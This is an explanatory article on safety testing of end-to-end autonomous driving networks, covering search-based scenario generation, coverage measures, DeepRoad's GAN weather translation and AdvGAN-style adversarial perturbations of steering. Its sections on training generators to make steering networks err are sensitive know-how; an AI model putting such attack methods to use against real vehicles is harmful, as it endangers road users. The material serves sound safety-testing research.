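# Search-based testing and GAN-based adversarial attacks as safety tests for end-to-end autonomous driving networks

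## What an end-to-end driving network does and how it is tested

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns data from a car's sensors directly into a steering angle, control commands or a planned path. Engineers train it as a whole for that one task, so it contains little readable code, and they find its faults mostly by testing. Search-based testing and GAN-based attacks are two families of testing methods. In search-based testing, a program generates test drives, runs them, and repeatedly alters those that brought the car closest to failure. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that train against each other until one of them produces realistic samples, usually images. A GAN-based attack uses this method to produce images or printed objects that make the driving network's output wrong.

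The traditional design of a self-driving car divides the work among separate modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes four: sensing collects the data, perception finds lanes, obstacles and signs, planning chooses a path, and control issues the steering and braking commands. An engineer can test each module separately and, after a crash, check whether perception missed a pedestrian or planning ignored one that perception had found. An end-to-end design merges perception, planning and control into a single learned module.

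The argument for merging perception and control is that every part of the network then adapts to the final task. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that engineers pick intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, and that a system built around those goals does not necessarily drive best. However, they concede that in their network, which has about 250,000 parameters, they cannot cleanly separate the layers that extract features from those that act as a controller.

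The term has since widened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end if it is trained for the final driving output, even if it builds maps and lists of objects along the way. Engineers can inspect those internal stages, but Guan and colleagues note that a unified network can still be harder to debug than a modular one, and that joint training can teach it shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion and underusing the cameras.

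### Three kinds of network

The networks differ considerably in their inputs and outputs, which limits what a tester can attack. In the table, LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser light, CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, and a waypoint is a position, relative to the car, that the car should pass through soon.

| Kind | Examples | Sensors | Route information | Output |
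|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network | DAVE-2 | One front camera | None | One steering command |
| Driving agent in CARLA | TransFuser, InterFuser | Three cameras, one LiDAR | Location of the next goal | Waypoints, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake |
| Planner | UniAD, VAD | Six cameras around the car | Turn left, turn right or go straight | A path for the next three seconds |

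Bojarski and colleagues built the DAVE-2 system at the chip maker NVIDIA. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its steering command and the driver's. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight gives zero instead of infinity. Two extra cameras, used only in training, supplied views from off the lane centre. These views were paired with commands that would bring the car back within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road. DAVE-2 does not control speed, so testing it can reveal only bad steering.

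The CARLA agents control the whole car. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) joins the three camera pictures into one image covering 132 degrees and sorts the LiDAR points into a grid covering 32 by 32 metres in front of the car. The network combines the two and predicts four waypoints, and a conventional controller steers and accelerates towards them. The system also has hand-written rules. For instance, if the car has stood still for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward unless the LiDAR detects something just ahead.

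InterFuser, described in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), goes further in this direction. Its network outputs ten waypoints, a map of surrounding objects, and the state of any traffic light or stop sign. A safety controller uses the extra outputs to work out a safe speed, and it stops the car if the light is not green. A crash in a test of either agent is therefore a failure of the network and its controller together, and deciding which was at fault takes further work.

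UniAD and VAD belong to the newer type with internal stages. UniAD (Hu, Yang and colleagues, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023) tracks other road users, draws a map, forecasts where everyone will go, and uses the results to plan a path. It then moves the path's points away from areas it predicts will be occupied. VAD (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *VAD*, 2023) represents lanes and movements as lines and arrows instead of dense grids, which makes it about two and a half times as fast as UniAD. Both teams worked with nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars, according to *VLP* (2024), which builds on both planners. UniAD and VAD plan from the camera images alone.

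### Input, oracle and measure

Any test of such a network needs something to vary, a rule (called an oracle) for deciding whether the result is a failure, and a number that summarises the results.

Tests can vary anything from the pixels of one image to a scenario, meaning a whole test drive. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario by the fixed surroundings (road shape, signs), the starting state of the moving objects, and what those objects then do, any of which can become a parameter.

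Bojarski and colleagues' own simulator test of DAVE-2 is a compact example. The inputs were recordings from about 100 miles of driving in New Jersey, in varied light and weather. The oracle was a distance: whenever the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The measure, which they called autonomy, charged six seconds for each intervention:

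autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in s) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. The formula is easy to apply, but it shows that an oracle can leave out how dangerous an error is. It deducts the same six seconds whether the car drifts 1.1 metres towards an empty verge or towards oncoming traffic.

When a test uses a single image, testers cannot watch the car drive, and the right steering angle is not obvious because several nearby angles would keep the car on the road. Testers can compare the network's angle with the one the human driver chose when the camera recorded the image. They can also alter the image and require the network's angle to stay close to the one it predicts for the original. This requirement is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes. For example, adding rain should not alter the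 steering on a gentle bend. DeepRoad, which uses a GAN to change the weather in driving images, relies on a rule of this kind.

CARLA tests count driving faults, called infractions. In the scoring that Chitta and colleagues use, each drive starts with a factor of 1.0, and every infraction multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. The driving score is that factor times the percentage of the route completed. A car that covers 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 38. On 36 long routes in dense traffic, TransFuser averaged 47. The rule-based driver it had learned to imitate, which could read every object's true position from the simulator, averaged 77. Because even a driver with perfect information scored well below 100, a tested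 network's crashes need to be compared with a baseline.

The test software can also distort a measure. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of CARLA routes for end-to-end networks, and found that its default controller often replaced the network's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When this was switched off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy driver that ignored all sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 48.57. Much of UniAD's original score had come from the controller, so a study of whether an attack makes a network drive worse first has to establish that the network is controlling the car. The paper also found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood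 still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight networks.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded data and a program scores its outputs, which have no effect on what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle and so determine the next image. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes closed-loop testing as giving the network control of the car, and open-loop testing as comparing the network's decisions with a human driver's recorded decisions.

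UniAD and VAD first became known for their open-loop scores. Over three seconds, UniAD's planned positions were on average 1.03 metres from those the human driver reached, and VAD's were 0.72 metres away. The planned paths would have hit something in 0.31% of cases for UniAD and 0.22% for VAD. Such tests require few resources, and anyone can repeat them exactly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure how errors build up, how other road users react, or how well the network recovers.

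A car travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading one degree off drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so after three seconds it has passed the one-metre limit in the DAVE-2 test. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's line at every frame, so it records the same small error repeatedly but never the departure from the lane. Open-loop errors may still predict closed-loop failures, and experiments have tested how well they do.

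Some tests combine features of open-loop and closed-loop testing. In a plain open-loop test, the other road users' movements and the tested car's images both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms drive the other cars and a simulator draws the images. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, draws new images as the tested car moves but lets the other cars repeat their recorded paths, so a car behind will not react if the tested car brakes. The DAVE-2 simulator worked in a similar way, by warping recorded video frames to match the position the car had reached. A collision in a test of this kind may result from the replay rather than from a fault in the network.

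### The search loop

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so random testing wastes most of its runs. The runs are also slow. Chitta and colleagues report that one evaluation on the official CARLA leaderboard, which has 100 routes, takes more than 100 hours. Search-based testing concentrates new runs on situations similar to those where earlier runs came close to failure.

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 testers and researchers, lists search-based methods alongside scenarios written by experts and scenarios drawn from recorded data. It gives the genetic algorithm, whose steps are modeled on evolution, as an example of a search algorithm.

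Suppose the tested car is driving at 20 metres per second when another car cuts in ahead. The test has two parameters, the other car's speed v and the gap g between the bumpers when it cuts in. To keep the arithmetic simple, a fixed rule replaces the network. The tested car does nothing for one second, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it has slowed to v. By then, it has closed the gap by (20 − v) + (20 − v)²/10 metres. The smallest distance between the cars is g minus that amount. This distance is the fitness function, the number the search tries to lower. The oracle reports a failure if the cars touch.

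| Generation | Speed of the other car (m/s) | Gap at cut-in (m) | Smallest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 13 | 25 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 0 (collision) |

The search starts with four random tests, simulates each one and computes its fitness. Selection keeps the two with the smallest distances, 6.4 and 13.1 metres. Crossover swaps their gaps, which yields a car at 13 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres and a car at 16 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres. Mutation then makes small random changes, shortening the first gap to 11 metres and lowering the second speed to 15 metres per second. In one of the two new tests, the tested car hits the other while still moving 3 metres per second faster. None of the first four tests had combined a slow car with a short gap. Crossover produced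 that combination, which alone would have left the cars ten centimetres apart, and mutation turned the near miss into a collision. A real search would now select from all six tests and continue until it had used up its budget, typically with many more parameters and with a simulator in place of the formula.

Another possible fitness function is time-to-collision, which Ding and colleagues describe as the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. At the moment of cutting in, it is 3.0 seconds in the best test of the first generation and 1.6 seconds in the test that ends in a collision.

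Without restrictions, the toy search would soon generate a car that cuts in two metres ahead at half the speed. Nobody could avoid that crash, so engineers would learn nothing about their network from it. The collision in the table is more useful because it was avoidable. A driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared would close in by only 6.6 metres and stay more than 4 metres clear, so the tested car is at fault. To find cases like this, searches need limits on their parameters or an oracle that discards unavoidable crashes. They also tend to return many near-copies of one failure. Ding and colleagues stress that generated scenarios should be physically possible and that testers want many different ones.

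The toy search used only the final result of each run. This is black-box testing, in which the tester has no access to the network's weights or gradients. (A gradient shows how a small change in each input or weight would change the output.) A white-box tester has that access and can calculate directly which pixels to change and by how much. Liao and colleagues also recognise a grey-box type, with partial access. An outside party who can run a commercial system but not open it can use only black-box methods.

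### From a GAN to an attack

A search produces a list of tests. Instead, one can train a network that produces them, and GANs are a common way to do this with images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a sample, such as a picture of a road. The discriminator, D, receives a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The two train on one objective, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

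min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture, G(z) is a generated one, and E is the average over many of them. If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. As the generated pictures improve, the discriminator becomes less able to tell them from real ones. Ideally, it ends up giving every picture 0.5, and the sum falls to about −1.39. Training alternates between the two networks, a few steps at a time. The generator never receives a description of what a road looks like and improves only through the discriminator's outputs.

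Nothing in this makes a driving network fail. An attack needs a further term in the generator's objective that rewards errors by the tested network. Let f(x) be the steering angle for the original image x, and let x′ be the generator's altered version of it. A simple form is:

generator's loss = log(1 − D(x′)) − λ · |f(x′) − f(x)|

Training lowers the loss, so the first part pushes x′ towards images that pass as real, and the second part towards images that change the steering. The number λ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. For example, one altered image might score 0.5 from the discriminator and shift the steering by 1 degree, while another scores only 0.1 but shifts the steering by 8 degrees. The first has the lower loss when λ is below about 0.084, and the second does when λ is above that value. An attack can therefore change the steering a lot with obvious alterations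 to the image, so its success rate means little without a description of how visible the changes were. Many designs add a third term that penalises the size of the change.

The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the network's output wrong. Training the generator on the steering term normally requires the gradient of f, which makes the attack white-box. An attacker without this access can train the generator against a different network and hope for transfer, meaning that the altered images also mislead the target network. Once trained, the generator alters each new image in a single pass, whereas a search would have to start again.

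Ding and colleagues describe the aim of the whole field as choosing a distribution of scenarios that maximizes the expected value of some risk measure. Search-based testing and GAN-based attacks both fit this description. A genetic algorithm shifts the distribution by selection, and an adversarial GAN shifts it by gradient steps. The two methods differ more in what they can readily vary. Search suits a few meaningful quantities, such as speeds, gaps and bends. A GAN can vary the tens of thousands of pixels in an image, but its output is harder to describe in words and harder to reproduce in the physical world unless someone prints it and puts it by a road.

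### Three meanings of coverage

A tester who has found some failures will want to know how much remains untested. The usual measure is coverage, a term with at least three meanings in this field.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the test set activates above some threshold at least once. If 800 of 1,000 units exceed the threshold, neuron coverage is 80%. Measuring it requires white-box access to the network. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has executed may contain a bug. The analogy is loose because a unit in a neural network has no separate function that one activation could verify.

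To measure feature coverage, the tester picks properties of the tests that a person can describe, divides them into bands and counts how many combinations the tests have reached. In the toy case, five bands of speed and six bands of gap make a grid of 30 cells. The six tests fall into six different cells, so feature coverage is 20%, and one cell contains a failure. This kind of grid is called a feature map, and searches for difficult road shapes use it to spread their tests out. The map can only show gaps along the axes the tester chose. If the network fails in low sun and the grid has no axis for light, full coverage will not reveal the failure.

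Requirements coverage is the share of the car's duties that at least one test has exercised. These duties include stopping at red lights, yielding to pedestrians, and keeping a distance from a car that merges. The cut-in search tests only one of these duties, however long it runs. Chitta and colleagues took a broader approach and built routes with seven of CARLA's types of traffic hazard, which are based on the US road safety agency's typology of pre-crash situations.

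A high figure in one sense doesn't mean the other two are high. Thousands of weather-altered photographs of one motorway might activate most of a network's units without testing whether the car stops for a person. Respondents to Liao and colleagues' survey listed more comprehensive testing criteria among their main unmet needs.

### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

In the toy case, one test in six ended in a collision. That ratio doesn't measure how often the car would crash on a road. The road failure rate is a sum over all possible scenarios, with each failure weighted by how often its scenario occurs in traffic. A search selects scenarios by how close they come to failure, so if it works well, a larger share of its tests will fail the longer it runs, even though the car stays the same. If one in 50,000 cut-ins on real roads were as tight as the failing one, and the car handled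 all the others, its failure rate per cut-in would be one in 50,000.

Importance sampling, a statistical method that weights each test by how likely it is in real traffic, can in principle correct for this. Ding and colleagues cite work that applies it to driving scenarios. The weights depend on knowing how common the rare situations are, and recorded data are scarcest for those situations. Any difference between the simulator and the road also affects the estimate. A search that finds no failures shows only that this search, with its parameters, fitness function and budget, did not find one.

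## DeepRoad: changing the weather in driving images with a GAN

DeepRoad, published in 2018, uses a GAN to make sunny photographs of a road look snowy or rainy, and counts how often a network's steering angle changes too much as a result. It responded to two methods from the previous year, DeepXplore and DeepTest, which altered images more crudely.

### DeepXplore and DeepTest

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared several networks with each other, so it didn't need to know the right steering angle. If three networks agree on an image but disagree on an altered version of it, at least one is probably wrong. For driving, the paper used three variants of DAVE-2 trained on a public set of road images from the online school Udacity.

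The search is white-box. It starts from an image on which all the networks agree, picks one network j at random, and changes the pixels step by step along the gradient to raise this sum:

Σ F_k(x) over all k ≠ j  −  λ₁ · F_j(x)  +  λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x) is network k's confidence in the answer all the networks initially gave, and f_n(x) is the output of a unit n that no test has activated yet. The formula is written for classifiers. The first two terms push network j away from the others. The third raises neuron coverage, and Pei and colleagues included it because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in different forms. To keep the images plausible, they allowed only three kinds of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one small rectangle, or scattering tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

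In one example, a slightly darker image changed a correct left turn into a right turn towards a guard rail. The search took about one second on a laptop to find each failure across 15 networks, which included photograph and malware classifiers as well as driving networks. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs. However, the method misses any error that all the networks share, and a tester with only one network cannot use it.

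*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needed only one network. It altered Udacity images in nine ways, including rotation, blur, and fog and rain effects made with Photoshop filters, and compared the network's steering with the human driver's. Since the networks missed the driver's angle slightly even on unaltered images, the metamorphic relation allowed the squared error on an altered image to be at most λ times the average squared error on the originals. A search then combined alterations and kept the combinations that raised neuron coverage. In the image-processing part of Chauffeur, a network that came third in a Udacity competition, 100 original images activated 46% of the units, and the search raised this to 88%.

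DeepTest found thousands of violations in three networks. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on their originals. Tian and colleagues used a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so typical errors were about 16 and 5 degrees. Part of that gap exists because they selected the violating images for their large errors. They also acknowledged that some violations were not faults. After a rotation of 30 degrees, for instance, the right steering angle depends on what is in the picture, so they reported bugs only for milder alterations.

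### Neuron coverage as a guide to failures

Both methods assume that activating new units helps to uncover new faults. Tian and colleagues supported this by showing that neuron coverage varies with the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for the Epoch network, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three values were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. Moreover, these results do not establish that coverage is linked to steering errors.

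Later studies mostly failed to find a link between neuron coverage and robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of how much an image must change before its classification changes. It had no significant correlation with a second robustness measure. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that a search produced fewer test inputs when it took neuron coverage into account.

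*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods uncover fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards an error. But retraining a network on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so coverage-driven tests seem to reach some faults that gradient-based tests leave in place. High coverage is still poor evidence that a network is safe. Much of this work used image classifiers, so a steering network would need its own study.

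### How DeepRoad turns sun into snow

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) focused on making the images realistic and did not use neuron coverage. They objected that drivers rarely see black patches like DeepXplore's, that DeepTest's fog ignores distance, and that its rain is drawn as lines over the picture, without the blur of a wet windscreen. When a network makes an error on such an image, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is a fault in the network or the unrealistic image.

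A GAN can learn what snow looks like from real photographs, but nobody has large sets of photographs showing the same road and traffic in both sun and snow. DeepRoad therefore uses UNIT, introduced in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017), which needs only a set of sunny pictures and an unrelated set of snowy ones. UNIT assumes that a sunny picture and its snowy counterpart can be represented by the same list of numbers, z, in a shared latent space. Ideally, z encodes only the shape of the road and the objects on it, and a generator adds the weather when it turns z back into a picture.

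For each kind of weather, UNIT has an encoder E that turns a picture into z, a generator G that turns z into a picture, and a discriminator D. If 1 stands for sun and 2 for snow, the snowy version of a sunny picture x is G₂(E₁(x)). Training combines three losses, each computed in both directions:

- The reconstruction loss is low when G₁(E₁(x)) matches x, so that z keeps the content of the picture.
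- The GAN loss works as in an ordinary GAN, with D₂ judging the snow pictures and D₁ the sunny ones.
- The cycle-consistency loss is low when a picture survives a round trip. The system turns x into snow and back into sun, and the result, G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x)))), should equal x.

With reconstruction alone, the two encoders could develop unrelated codes, and the snow generator would be unable to decode z from a sunny image. *GANtruth* (2018), a paper on translating driving scenes, explains that UNIT prevents this by sharing weights between the encoders' last layers and between the generators' first layers. None of the losses rewards steering errors, so DeepRoad differs from attacks that train a generator to cause them, and it works as a black-box test.

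Zhang and colleagues took their sunny pictures from Udacity. For the other two kinds of weather, they took 1,000 frames each from a 29-minute YouTube video of heavy snow and a 69-minute video of hard rain, and removed frames with moving wipers by hand. The trained generators then converted sunny motorway frames from two Udacity test recordings, one with 15,212 frames and the other with 5,614. For each frame, the metamorphic relation requires

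|f(τ(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

where f is the steering network, τ(x) is the frame in its new weather, and ε is the error bound. Any frame that breaks the relation counts as one inconsistent behaviour.

### What the counts show

DeepRoad tested three networks from the Udacity competition. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture between frames, and derives the steering angle from it. Chauffeur combines information from the previous 100 frames. Rwightman's design is not public, but anyone can run the network.

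| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

These are counts of frames, but Zhang and colleagues do not state how many frames each test used. Autumn was inconsistent on 25% of the frames if the rain test used both recordings, or 94% if it used only the shorter one. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so thousands of inconsistent frames may come from far fewer places on the road.

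It is also unclear how serious a 10-degree difference is. Pei and colleagues describe the Udacity labels as steering-wheel angles, while Tian and colleagues describe them as angles of the front wheels, with a maximum of 25 degrees either way. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels, so if the labels are steering-wheel angles, the front wheels would differ by less than one degree. Even that would move a car travelling at 20 metres per second about 80 centimetres sideways if it lasted a full second, but an open-loop test cannot show whether it would last.

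Zhang and colleagues use the counts to compare the networks' robustness, and they find Rwightman the most robust, even though Autumn and Chauffeur ranked higher in the competition. But the relation compares each network only with itself. A network that always steered straight ahead would have no inconsistencies, even though it would leave the road at a bend. DeepTest's relation would detect such a network because it uses the human driver's angle. Without each network's error relative to the driver, we can't tell whether Rwightman's low counts reflect robustness or weak responses to everything.

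Autumn's rain results are odd. The network had 5,279 inconsistent frames at every bound, so every frame that differed by more than 10 degrees also differed by more than 40. In snow, 88% of its inconsistent frames exceeded the 40-degree bound, compared with 13% for Chauffeur. A network that was merely less accurate in bad weather should also produce many medium-sized errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it uses no history. This fits poorly with their description of the network, which uses optical flow computed from successive frames. Another possible explanation, inferred here and not tested by them, is that the GAN translated each frame separately and drew streaks and textures differently from one frame to the next. The optical-flow step would have registered these changes as movement, giving Autumn motion data unlike anything in its training, and its output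 could have jumped to an extreme value. If so, much of the count measures flicker between generated images and is weak evidence about driving in rain. A software fault in the flow step could also produce the same pattern. Running Autumn on real rain footage, or on frames with an overlay that moves smoothly, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

DeepRoad's second part checks whether images taken while the car is driving are too different from the training images. It passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained on general photographs, to extract features that describe content and texture. It then compresses these features to three numbers and measures the average distance to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system does not steer and asks the driver to take over.

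With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones, so a driver would get a false alarm on about one sunny frame in five. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube, so they also differed from the training images in camera and location, and the check may have responded partly to those differences. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the rejected images were the ones on which the networks steered badly.

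DeepRoad used only real photographs in this experiment. It could have used the same distance measure to check how close its generated rain was to real rain, but it leaves readers to judge that from examples.

### When a changed steering angle is not an error

The metamorphic relation is a valid oracle only if the new picture shows the same road situation and the correct steering stays the same, but either condition can fail.

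Zhang and colleagues concede that their GAN may leave out trees or cars. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this, since a car missing from the snowy picture is hard to restore when the picture is translated back to sunny. But the penalty can be small, because a distant car measuring 15 by 10 pixels fills only 0.2% of a 76,800-pixel image. *Cross-Domain Medical Image Translation by Shared Latent Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020) reports that UNIT and a related method, CycleGAN, both lost detailed structures when translating body scans. Road scenes are very different from scans, but they also contain fine details, such as lane lines. UNIT also depends on the two sets of pictures having similar patterns, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), and DeepRoad's sunny and snowy pictures came from different roads.

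Lane lines are another difficulty because real snow covers them, so a generator trained on real snow may be right to remove them. A human driver would then follow tyre tracks or the edge of the road, and a network that swerves has a real weakness. But if the generator removes those cues too, the relation requires the network to keep to a lane that no driver could follow.

The other condition is that the correct steering stays the same. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, left snow and rain out of their tests because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle. This problem matters most when the error bound is small. In snow, a careful driver mainly slows down for a bend, which a steering network cannot do, and reduced grip alone would hardly justify a 40-degree difference in steering on a motorway.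 The largest inconsistencies are therefore more likely to come from a fault in the network or a defect in the generated image, and the DeepRoad experiment does not distinguish between the two.

UNIT also has the practical limit that it produces only one snowy version of each picture, so a tester cannot adjust the snowfall. Its successor, MUNIT, represents content and style separately, so it can show one road in many styles. As Baresi and colleagues describe, a later tool, TACTICS, combines search-based and GAN-based testing by using a search to find critical weather conditions and MUNIT to generate images of them.

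### Diffusion models inside a simulator

Newer work relies less on GANs. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and found that they used a range of models, including language models, models that handle both text and images, and diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, usually guided by a text description. It is already trained, so the tester does not have to collect pictures of each kind of weather.

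Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to change the scenery in a running simulator, so the test is closed-loop. They compared three strategies. Instruction-editing changes the whole picture according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels, which the simulator can identify exactly, and repaints everything else. The third adds a refinement step that blends the road with the repainted surroundings.

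They also added the check on image content that DeepRoad lacked. A separate network marks the road in the original and altered pictures, and the system discards the altered picture if the similarity score for the two road shapes is below 0.9. To test this check, they asked people whether pairs of pictures showed the same road. On the 87 pairs where people largely agreed, the check wrongly accepted 3 pictures and wrongly rejected 16. The paper reports the wrong acceptances as 3% of all pairs, but they make up 6% of the 51 pictures that the check accepted. The 6% figure is more relevant to a tester, who uses only accepted pictures.

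Diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image and could draw consecutive frames very differently. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion models' output to train a CycleGAN for each condition and strategy as a faster substitute. Others use CycleGANs to make simulator images look like photographs, but these learned to copy the diffusion models' changes. They took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by only 2%.

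They tested four steering networks, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, in nine conditions such as desert, night and dust storm. In 108 simulations, the cars left the road or hit something 600 times, about 20 times as often as under the simulator's own weather and lighting. That ratio compares totals, so it depends partly on how many conditions each group included. Instruction-editing accounted for 411 of the 600 failures, but people rated its pictures the least realistic, and the content check rejected about 48% of them. The 189 failures from the two inpainting strategies are better evidence of faults in the networks. Retraining on the altered pictures reduced failures under the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average.

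The same method worked on InterFuser, the CARLA agent with three cameras and a LiDAR. On ten routes, InterFuser committed no infractions with the original images. With altered camera images and unaltered LiDAR data, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. For these tests, the content check also covered traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. But the check compares the areas that objects occupy, and a traffic light occupies the same area whether it is red or green. Some of the red-light infractions could therefore come from lights that the CycleGAN had recoloured. Looking at the saved frames would show whether this happened.

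### PerturbationDrive and the return of simple filters

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used filters like DeepTest's in closed-loop tests. They left out GANs because a CycleGAN works only on images resembling its training set. Their software library, PerturbationDrive, applied 32 kinds of image change to the camera frames, each at five strengths. They tested a version of DAVE-2 that also controls speed, trained separately for two simulators. With unaltered camera frames, it completed all ten test roads in both simulators.

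The filters had very different effects in the two simulators. With the snow filter, the car completed 30% of its runs in Udacity and 96% in Donkey Car. With higher contrast, it completed 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the larger number of failures in Udacity to how the simulators model the car's movement, and the two trained networks also differed. A statement such as "DAVE-2 fails in snow" therefore means little unless the simulator and training data are specified.

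Unrealistic filters were still useful for training. After a short round of retraining on filtered images, the share of roads completed in the Udacity simulator's own weather rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 64% to 78% in clear weather. The retraining also used new roads, so some of the gain probably came from those. But the steering became less smooth in most conditions.

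*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an extended version of the library, which now also works with CARLA. Its new rain and snow effects move smoothly from frame to frame, which removes the kind of flicker that may have disrupted Autumn. The library can also restrict a change to the pixels that most influence the network's output. The paper reports no new failure rates.

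The new version can also use a genetic algorithm to search for failures by varying the number of bends, their average sharpness, and the type and strength of the image change. The algorithm works better when neighbouring values have similar effects, but types such as "fog" and "blur" have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked the types by how much they had disrupted DAVE-2 in 2,450 scenarios across the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. The effects of snow and contrast had differed strongly between the two simulators, so the ranking may not hold for another network, and testers would benefit from measuring it again first.

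## AdvGAN: learned image perturbations against steering networks

Unlike DeepRoad, AdvGAN directly trains its generator to cause errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). Deng, Zheng and colleagues adapted it to steering networks in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) and compared it with four other attacks. AdvGAN succeeded on at least 98% of images when they trained the generator against the network under attack, but on at most 2.5% when they trained it against a different network.

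### How large a steering change counts

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A steering network outputs a number, and almost any change to the image moves that number a little, so the tester has to decide how large a shift matters. Deng and colleagues count an attack as successful if

|f(x′) − f(x)| > 0.3

on a steering scale from −1 to 1, where f(x) is the network's output for the original image and f(x′) its output for the altered one.

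An earlier experiment shows why a threshold is needed. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked a steering network and reported that its squared error rose by a factor of up to 69. In their printed example, however, the steering angle changed only from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The network had been very accurate on the original image, so a small shift greatly multiplied its error.

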